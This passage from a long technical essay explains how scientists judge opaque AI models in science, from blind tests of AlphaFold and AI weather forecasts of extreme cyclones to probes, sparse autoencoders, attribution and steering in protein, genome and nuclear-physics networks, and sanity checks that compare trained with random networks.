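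In Duede's other example, researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random place that had an aftershock than to a random place that didn't. The network's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory and 0.5 for guessing. They then found three physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede points out that a theory using these quantities has to be justified by its own success and its fit with the rest of physics, so it doesn't matter whether the network represents them.

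Later work partly supports him. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two fitted parameters predicted aftershocks as well as the network, which had 13,451 parameters. The formula used only the distance from the earthquake and how far the fault had slipped. They didn't need to look inside the network to test the idea it had inspired. But their result also weakens the case for the stress quantities, and someone who had taken the network's high accuracy as evidence for those quantities would have been too confident.

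Duede's argument doesn't apply when the output is itself the finding, and he gives protein folding as an example. A crystallographer who uses AlphaFold's prediction as a first guess and corrects it against X-ray measurements has independent evidence for the final structure. A biologist who accepts the prediction without checking it has to rely on AlphaFold's track record.

### The records of AlphaFold and the weather models

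AlphaFold's track record is unusually good evidence because the tests were blind, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers and its developers couldn't have adjusted it to fit them. Since 1994, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has given participants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found, or are about to find, but haven't published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of the protein backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

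Weather provides many more tests, because forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is the usual standard of comparison, began running its own AI model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025.

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than everyday weather. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared recent AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain they are. For each cyclone, they turned each model's forecasts into a probability map and checked how much probability the map gave to the storm's actual position. Google's FGN model did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025, and GenCast, another Google model, did better on 78%.

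These figures leave out 12 of the year's 53 strong cyclones because not every model produced enough usable tracks for them. The researchers also started from cyclones that had actually happened, so false alarms didn't count against any model. Both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble came closer.

Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from both general weather data and a database of historical cyclones, has more encouraging results for intensity. Its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that its forecasts of the track, intensity and size of cyclones from 2023 to 2025 were on average at least a day ahead of the leading operational models, meaning its four-day forecasts were about as accurate as their three-day forecasts.

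By Durán and Formanek's standard, this is good evidence for trusting AI forecasts of everyday weather and most cyclone paths, but weaker evidence for trusting forecasts of unusual paths. Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it did worse on rare tracks that turn suddenly.

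### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

A track record only covers events that have already happened. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI model can forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its training data. The researchers removed the strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, which come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. FourCastNet uses the current values of 20 atmospheric variables to predict their values six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast further ahead.

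The stronger a cyclone is, the lower the air pressure at its centre. The researchers removed every moment when pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which roughly meant removing all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, where 5 is the strongest. This removed a quarter of the data. They used five training sets in total and trained five copies of the model on each, starting from different random parameters. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, defined as those whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

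| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as Full |
| noTC | All strong tropical cyclones | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| noWP | Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | In the Western Pacific, much better than noTC but usually worse than Full |
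| noNA | Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | In the North Atlantic, much better than noTC but worse than Full |

The Rand models show that noTC didn't fail merely because it had less data. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Nearly all the Full and Rand forecasts had its pressure falling to 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every noTC forecast predicted that the hurricane would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started noTC from cyclones already stronger than any in its training data, it again predicted that they would weaken.

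The noTC models did about as well as the others on global weather, Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and even the tracks of the strongest cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in a global climate simulation. Doubling typical errors at those points would raise a model's global average error by only 0.5%. A forecaster looking at the usual scores would therefore have had no warning.

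FourCastNet took relatively little compute to train and is older than most of the models in the 2025 comparison, so the result may not fully apply to them. Sun and colleagues expect it to, because newer models learn in much the same way. The experiment isn't evidence that operational models fail on Category 5 cyclones, since their training data includes some, but it suggests that they could fail on even stronger ones.

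The researchers also checked whether the forecast winds obeyed a basic physical relationship. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air near the ground,

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where V is the speed of the circling wind, r the distance from the centre, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward push from the circling motion and the Earth's rotation. ERA5's cyclones satisfy this equation. Those forecast by the Full models didn't within about 200 km of the centre, and they were no closer to satisfying it than noTC's. So a model can forecast a cyclone's pressure fairly well while getting the relationship between its wind and pressure wrong.

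### Unprecedented heat and rain

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing AI models on real events beyond the range of their training data. They found every time in 2020 that the temperature or wind speed at a location broke its record for that month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although many came from neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm.

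Most of the AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based model on the full dataset, but the physics-based model did better on record-breaking events at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the event exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were held near the old maximum. They also tended to fail on the same events, which confirms that agreement between such models is weak evidence that they are right.

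Each of these AI models gives a single forecast instead of a range. Developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes and so tends to smooth out extremes. But the gap was largest for short forecasts, which have the least uncertainty to average over, so smoothing probably isn't the whole explanation.

The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 looks like a counterexample. In ERA5, the area around the city received an average of 60 mm in 12 hours, while the most in the training data was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

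*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that GraphCast and AIFS could have learned to forecast the rain in Dubai from storms of the same type that had brought as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The paper calls this translocation, and it is similar to how noWP could forecast strong Pacific cyclones after seeing Atlantic ones. The forecasts alone might also suggest that the models can extrapolate from weak storms to stronger ones. To test the two explanations, the researchers measured which parts of the input affected the predicted rain, and fine-tuned models on altered data. The results favoured translocation, and the researchers found no evidence of extrapolation.

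Which explanation is right affects which future storms the models can forecast. If they can extrapolate, they may forecast a storm stronger than any on record, but if they rely on translocation, they should be able to forecast a storm that is new to a region only when similar ones have happened elsewhere. The evidence for translocation is still indirect. The clearest test would be to retrain GraphCast without the strong storms from other regions, but the researchers considered this too expensive.

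### Understanding the world with a model nobody understands

Scientists often want to understand why something happens, not only predict it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that an opaque model can help them do so. In her view, the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her examples include two opaque networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the link is fairly strong. The other was said to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There was little independent evidence for the proposed biological connection, and the network might have been responding to grooming or to how people took their photos. We can therefore learn less about sexual orientation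 from this network than about skin cancer from the first.

Räz and Beisbart (2022) reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that this depends on what "understanding" means. An opaque network can help if understanding only means knowing that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. But if it means being able to explain why a particular mole is cancerous, a person has to grasp an explanation, which a network that nobody understands doesn't provide.

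The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds. Sullivan accepts that it matters which high-level features a model relies on, even if the details of its calculations don't. Identifying those features often requires some study of the model. For example, doctors already knew that COVID-19 affects the lungs and that X-rays can show this, so the scientific link behind the COVID-19 classifiers seemed strong. But the networks were partly relying on the letters at the edge of the image, which evidence about the disease couldn't have revealed.

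People may also think they understand more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024) warn that scientists may mistake a model's accurate predictions for their own understanding of a subject. Scientists may also study mainly the questions that AI tools can answer, without noticing what they have left out. For example, biologists who rely on AlphaFold might neglect proteins that have no stable shape. Or they may treat a tool as objective when it reflects the choices of the people who made it. Messeri and Crockett draw partly on experiments in which people overestimated how well they understood everyday objects such as zips until they had to explain them. Their warning is plausible, but they don't measure how often scientists make this mistake with AI.

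### When output tests are enough

Testing the outputs is enough when the tests are easy to run, the right answers come from a source independent of the model, and the tests cover the conditions in which people will use it. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Paris meets all three conditions. So does a new cap set, because anyone can check it. The CASP protein structure competition meets them for natural proteins like those it includes, but good results there are weak evidence that a model can handle the redesigned binding pockets that AlphaFold 3 and similar models handled badly. The first tests of the COVID-19 classifiers were not independent, because the test images came from the same two sources as the training images.

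A model's reliability on rare events is hard to test because there are few cases to test it on. Suppose a model has a probability p of seriously failing on any given Category 5 cyclone, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n cyclones without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10% and n = 20, this is about 12%, so even a perfect record on 20 cyclones wouldn't rule out a failure rate of one in ten. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, forecasters would need about 300 cyclones without a failure. At about six Category 5 cyclones a year, this would take 50 years, and the climate would change in the meantime.

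Researchers can sometimes get around this by withholding data, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet. This output test didn't require anyone to interpret the parameters, but it took 25 training runs, each lasting about a week on four processors, and the researchers had to know in advance which kind of event to withhold. Evidence about how a model works can help show which conditions are most likely to make it fail, if the explanation is correct. Such evidence matters even more when nobody can check the outputs at all, because there is then no record of the model's accuracy.

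## How is learned structure read out of a network?

Because a network often spreads information over many numbers, researchers need tools to find it. They use probes to test whether a layer contains a particular piece of information, and sparse autoencoders to look for features that nobody specified in advance. Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, and interventions test whether changing a feature changes the output.

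### Probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts some property of the input:

ŷ = w · h + b

The prediction is ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, and b is an offset. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a protein model represents how exposed each amino acid is to water. The researcher runs the model on many proteins, records h for each amino acid and looks up the true exposure, y. The researcher then chooses w and b to make ŷ as close as possible to y on some of the proteins, and measures the error on the others. The model's own parameters stay fixed. For a yes-or-no property, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−ŷ)) converts ŷ into a probability.

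Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could compute the property from other information in the layer. Some researchers also limit the probe to a few neurons, each of which is a single number in the activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applied this method to language models and found some neurons that respond to one thing and others that respond to several unrelated things.

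As with the force in the orbital networks, a probe may find information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two neurons, where h₁ is the temperature and h₂ is the humidity. If the later layers compute 3h₁, the probe ŷ = h₂ predicts humidity perfectly, although humidity has no effect on the output. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can only find properties that someone has already thought of.

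### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It relies on the hypothesis that networks store features in superposition. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This can work if only a few features are active at a time (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

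The SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, one for each feature. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, which together form the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

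over millions of activations. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the use of features, with λ setting the balance. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

For example, suppose x has two entries, b is zero, and the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

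| Activation | Exact reconstruction | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3d₁ + 4d₂ | 7 |
| (3, 4) | 5d₃ | 5 |
| (5, 4) | 5d₁ + 4d₂ | 9 |
| (5, 4) | 2d₁ + 5d₃ | 7 |

The penalty favours the smaller sum, so the best description of (3, 4) uses only d₃, and the best description of (5, 4) uses d₁ and d₃. An encoder gives these strengths if it computes x₁ − 3x₂/4 for the first feature, x₂ − 4x₁/3 for the second and 5x₂/4 for the third, and then applies ReLU. But with the same encoder, the SAE reconstructs (0, 4) as (3, 8). No encoder of this form finds the best strengths for every input, which is one reason SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly.

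The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. With λ = 0.1, describing (3, 4) as 5d₃ gives a loss of 0.5. Lowering the strength to 4.95 adds a reconstruction error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest strengths and setting the others to zero. If the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, it gives (3, 4) the strengths 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the 5 remains and the reconstruction is exact. But the SAE can't then rebuild (5, 4), which needs two features, so the result depends on the researcher's choice of k.

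The directions a network learns in training have no names. To find out what one stands for, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or compare it with existing labels.

A good reconstruction shows that the dictionary describes the activations compactly, but not that the network computes with those features. Reconstructions of large models' activations have also had substantial errors. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but in the extreme case, a dictionary with one feature for every data point explains nothing.

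Some structure may also not fit into a single direction. The forum post *weird features in protein llms the gram lens* describes a protein model that represents the alpha helix, a common coil in proteins, as a pattern of similarities between amino acids along the chain. A reader would have to find many separate SAE features to see this pattern. Matryoshka SAEs partly address the related problem of scale. Small dictionaries are nested inside larger ones, and each is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own, so the smallest has to capture the broadest features. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs matched or outperformed ordinary and TopK SAEs on a protein model with 3 billion parameters.

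### Attribution

Once the features have names, a researcher may want to know which of them produced a particular output. A simple attribution score multiplies a feature's strength by the slope of the output y with respect to that strength:

aᵢ = fᵢ · ∂y/∂fᵢ

In the weather example, where y = 3h₁, a temperature of 20 gets a score of 20 × 3 = 60. Humidity gets a score of zero because the output's slope with respect to humidity is zero.

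The score can be badly wrong when the output levels off. Suppose y equals f up to f = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At f = 2 the slope is zero, so the score is zero, although removing the feature would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, instead averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline f′ to the actual value f:

aᵢ = (fᵢ − f′ᵢ) × (average of ∂y/∂fᵢ along the path)

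With a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The scores of all features add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs.

These scores depend on the baseline, and they divide credit among features whose effects may not be separable. If y = f₁ × f₂ and both strengths are 1, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2, but removing either one reduces the output to zero. Each score also applies to only one input, so it doesn't give a general rule.

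People sometimes treat a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much one position in a sequence draws on another, as attribution. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strongest attention weights in protein models connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review warns that this correlation doesn't prove the model relies on the folded structure for its predictions.

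### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change it and run the rest of the network. If dᵢ is the feature's direction and fᵢ its strength, the new activation is

h′ = h + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ

where s is the strength the researcher wants. Setting s to zero is called ablation and removes the feature. Setting it to some other value, often a high one, is called steering. In the weather example, ablating humidity changes nothing, which reveals what the probe missed.

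Patching replaces a feature's strength on one input with its strength on another. Suppose a model gives a protein a stability score of 0.9 and a mutated version 0.1. The researcher runs the model on the mutated protein but sets one feature to the strength it had on the original. If the score rises to 0.7, patching that feature has restored (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 75% of the difference.

Ablating a feature may have no effect even when the network uses it, because another part of the network may supply the same information. Steering may set a feature to a strength that never occurs on real inputs, so its effect may be a poor guide to the network's normal behaviour. Even a perfect intervention only provides evidence about how the network works, and doesn't show whether what the network has learned is true of the world.

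### A helix in a model of atomic nuclei

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, used several of these methods on a network that predicts the properties of atomic nuclei. They chose nuclear physics because it already has a good approximate theory, so they could compare what they found with it. A nucleus contains Z protons and N neutrons, for a total of A particles. Its binding energy is the energy needed to pull them all apart. A formula from 1935 estimates it as

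E = a_V·A − a_S·A^(2/3) − a_C·Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A·(N − Z)²/A + δ

The volume term a_V·A represents the attraction between neighbouring particles. The next term corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third for the electrical repulsion between protons. The asymmetry term lowers the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons are unequal. The pairing term δ is positive if Z and N are both even and negative if both are odd.

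The researchers trained networks on data for 3,363 nuclei. Each proton number Z and neutron number N began as its own random list of numbers. After training, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Projected onto the first three of these directions, the lists for successive neutron numbers formed a helix, and so did those for protons. Setting all but a few components to zero preserved most of the network's accuracy, so the remaining directions mattered to its predictions.

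The helix appeared only in networks that had learned to predict binding energy. To find out what it did, Kitouni and colleagues fitted an equation to it, changed one part of the equation at a time and fed the altered helix back into the network.

| Change to the helix | Effect on predicted energy per particle | Matching term |
|---|---|---|
| Longer axis | Rises by a roughly constant amount | Volume |
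| Larger radius | Falls more steeply on either side of the most stable nucleus | Asymmetry |
| Doubled frequency | Has two peaks instead of one | None |

The first match makes sense because dividing a_V·A by the number of particles, A, gives a constant. The researchers present the second only as a hypothesis. They worked out both matches mainly in a network trained on energies calculated from the 1935 formula, where the helix was cleaner. That network unsurprisingly reflected the formula's terms, but making the same changes to a network trained on real data provides some support for the matches.

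They then looked at the last layer before the output. For each component, they listed its value for every nucleus and compared this list with the values of each theoretical term, using the cosine similarity

sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when they are perpendicular. The largest component resembled the volume term, and a much smaller one resembled the pairing term. Another had a staircase pattern that the 1935 formula doesn't predict. It resembled a correction from the later shell model, in which nuclei are especially stable when Z or N is a "magic number" such as 28, 50 or 82.

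The staircase is the closest this study comes to a discovery, since someone who knew only the 1935 formula could have learned from it that the formula was missing something. But subtracting the formula's predictions from the measured energies also reveals the magic numbers, without any network. Kitouni and colleagues call their matching method a simple heuristic and show a few visually convincing examples. They could choose from many components and several terms, so some good matches could have occurred by chance.

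The helix depends partly on how the researchers trained the network, so it isn't itself a fact about nuclei, but the ordering of the numbers probably reflects the physics. When they trained a network without weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, its accuracy was roughly comparable and the numbers still formed a continuous curve, but not a helix. Their explanation is that a helix winds around zero, which keeps the parameters small while leaving enough space between neighbouring numbers.

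They also used symbolic regression on two of the components to derive a new formula for binding energy. Its typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the 1935 formula. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the 1935 formula usually has an error of around 3,000 keV when its coefficients are fitted carefully. The new formula was also harder to interpret.

### Protein features and missing annotations

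The nuclear study began with a theory of about a dozen terms, whereas biologists have thousands of labels for parts of proteins. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used these labels to score SAE features from ESM-2, a protein language model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids. The smallest version of ESM-2 has 8 million parameters and six layers of 320 neurons. For each layer, Simon and Zou trained SAEs with 10,240 features on activations from 5 million proteins.

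They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label binding sites and other parts of proteins. The comparison covered 433 kinds of label, which they call concepts, in 50,000 proteins. It used two quantities:

- **Precision** is the share of the amino acids marked by the feature that have the label.
- **Recall** is the share of labelled regions in which the feature marks at least one amino acid.

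The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Simon and Zou counted a feature as matching a concept if F1 exceeded 0.5 in each half of the proteins.

Counting recall by region instead of by amino acid can greatly raise a feature's F1 score. One feature marks just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region several hundred amino acids long, and marks nothing else. Its precision is therefore 1, but it marks only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, so ordinary recall would give it an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou's method gives it an F1 of 1 because the feature marks part of every such region. This is reasonable for a feature that detects a small, characteristic part of a region, but a high score doesn't mean that the feature marks the whole region or represents the region's function.

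| | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number in each layer | 10,240 | 320 |
| Most that matched a concept in any layer | 2,548 | 46 |
| Share of that layer | 25% | 14% |
| Different concepts matched | 143 | 15 |

*From conservation scores to language models* reports that the journal version gives 2,309 matching features instead of 2,548. This count exaggerates the advantage of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) over individual neurons, because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The number of different concepts the features match is better evidence that the SAE separates information that neurons mix together. In a control with shuffled parameters, no features matched biological concepts, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid.

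Fewer than 20% of features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe 1,200 features from examples. Claude then used each description to predict the feature's peak activation in new proteins, and the median correlation with the true values was 0.72. This doesn't test whether the descriptions identify the right amino acids, because Claude predicted only the peak and also received Swiss-Prot's information about each protein.

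Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature marks a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It responded strongly to one protein without the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the pattern. A second feature responded to a protein that lacked the label for a type of protein-cutting enzyme, and other databases supported adding that label. A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody had verified these sites.

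In the first two cases, a feature identified a real omission, but other databases already contained the missing information. In a public peer review of *InterPLM*, reviewers asked whether BLAST, a standard tool that searches for similar sequences, would have found the missing labels anyway. If so, biologists would have learned something about ESM-2 from the SAE but little new about proteins.

Simon and Zou also used steering to test whether ESM-2 uses some of its features. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features respond to this pattern. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine and, three positions later, a hidden amino acid. Increasing any of the three features at the visible glycine raised the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position. Steering features that respond to glycine in general affected only the steered position. This is good evidence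 that ESM-2 uses the three features to continue the pattern. Binding sites would be a harder test, because there is no equally simple way to tell whether a new sequence is right.

Laboratory measurements provide a more independent check on whether features reflect biology. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations that replace one amino acid. Proteins lost more function in experiments when the mutation weakened features matching known functional sites at more positions. The SAEs had not been trained on any experimental results. This correlation links the features to real effects but doesn't show how the mutations cause the damage.

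### Genome models and transcoders

Biologists have used the same approach on DNA. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, released in 2025, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence and was trained on about 9 trillion letters from all branches of life. Researchers at the institute and the company Goodfire trained a TopK-style SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of the 7-billion-parameter version. Some features marked the boundaries between a gene's coding and non-coding parts, and others corresponded to alpha helices in the proteins that the DNA encodes. Features for gene structure also picked out the expected parts of woolly mammoth genes, although the mammoth's genome was not in the training data.

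One feature was active on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. It was also active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store short pieces of DNA from viruses that have infected them. This suggests that the feature represents viral DNA in general. But CRISPR arrays also have a regular, repeating layout, and where the feature is active doesn't by itself show whether it responds to that layout or to the viral DNA.

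An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how one layer turns them into the next. A transcoder is a similar network that receives the input x to part of a layer and predicts that part's output z:

ẑ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Training minimises |z − ẑ|² while keeping few features active. Researchers can then trace how features in different layers affect each other. If an earlier feature has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and a later feature reads activations with weights eⱼ, the earlier feature directly contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to the later one, ignoring any rescaling between layers. For fᵢ = 5, dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, −0.5), the contribution is 5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.

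*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) trained both SAEs and transcoders on ESM-2 and found that both gave features easier to interpret than neurons. However, a transcoder could accurately predict the output of the part of the network it imitates by using a different calculation. Researchers therefore still have to test any mechanism they find in it by intervening on the original network.

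### AI agents that test descriptions

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* used a sparse autoencoder to look for what makes small antibodies stable at high temperatures. It found known factors and new candidates, but interpreting each feature still relied heavily on experts. Since 2023, researchers have asked language models to describe each feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) warned that such summaries can create an illusion of understanding when a neuron's behaviour is more complex than they suggest.

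*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that describes a model's features and tests the descriptions. An AI agent proposes a description of a feature, then writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't. It runs the target model on all 24 and scores the description on seven measures, such as how well it separates the two groups. The agent then revises the description based on its weakest scores. If descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, the system reports that the feature has several meanings.

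One feature in Google's Gemma 2 was initially described as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. Testing it on newly written examples was enough to show that it responded to informal French, which happened to be common in the troubleshooting examples. The same kind of confounding misled the COVID-19 classifiers.

The overall results alone don't show that revision usually helps. A revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the process, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each initial description was ranked against up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance, though the chance level is lower for features with fewer revisions. The agent also used the same seven measures to improve the descriptions and to rank them.

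The seven measures concern when a feature is active. The system can also steer the feature to see how it affects the output, but this test is optional and doesn't count towards the ranking by default. A description can therefore rank first even if nobody has checked whether the model uses the feature.

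## How can one tell a real feature from an artefact of the method?

A method that searches for features will usually return some, even if the network has learned nothing. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem in neuroscience by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small volumes of tissue separately, so random noise was likely to make a few pass.

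The same arithmetic applies to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a researcher tests 10,240 features for a link with some property, and accepts any link that chance would produce no more than 5% of the time, about 512 meaningless features will pass. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here from 0.05 to about 0.000005. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately reproduces the salmon error in BERT, a 2018 language model, after giving it random parameters. Without a correction, several components of the model's activations correlate with whether a film review is positive.

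A correction removes errors of this kind, but it doesn't help when a pattern is far stronger than chance and also appears in an untrained network. To detect that, researchers need a null model, a baseline with nothing to find.

### Saliency maps of random networks

Saliency maps, like those of the COVID-19 classifiers, were an early case. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. If a map stays the same when the parameters change, it can't be showing what the network learned. For the function y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, by contrast, a map based on slopes is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights.

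*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the popular methods that failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the slope of the output with respect to each pixel but discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Weili Nie and colleagues showed in 2018 that this partly reconstructs the input image. A map of a bird photograph therefore shows a crisp bird regardless of what the network has learned.

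*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that don't modify the gradients produce different maps when the model's weights are randomised. For integrated gradients, randomising the last layer reduced the rank correlation between the original and new maps to nearly zero.

The test can also mislead, because in a photograph of a single bird, a good map and an edge detector would both highlight the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the test more informative by using images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so that the right object to highlight was known. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one.

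### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | Every parameter, as it was before training |
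| Re-randomised | Every parameter, with the mean and variance of the trained values |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Everything except the tables that link tokens to lists of numbers |
| Control | The numbers that represent a token, which change each time it appears |

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described 100 features from each SAE. It then received texts with some tokens marked and used each description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions did worse.

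A random network can score well because it still represents each token consistently, which can produce features that are easy to describe. For example, one feature of an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and one in a re-randomised model responded to "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark. The control has no such features because its tokens have no consistent representation.

The mathematics is simple for a single layer without its fixed function. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of strengths with few active entries and the columns of D are feature directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives

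Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active but in new directions, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs, but they do not determine which effect matters more.

The descriptions scored alike, but the features differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

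H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

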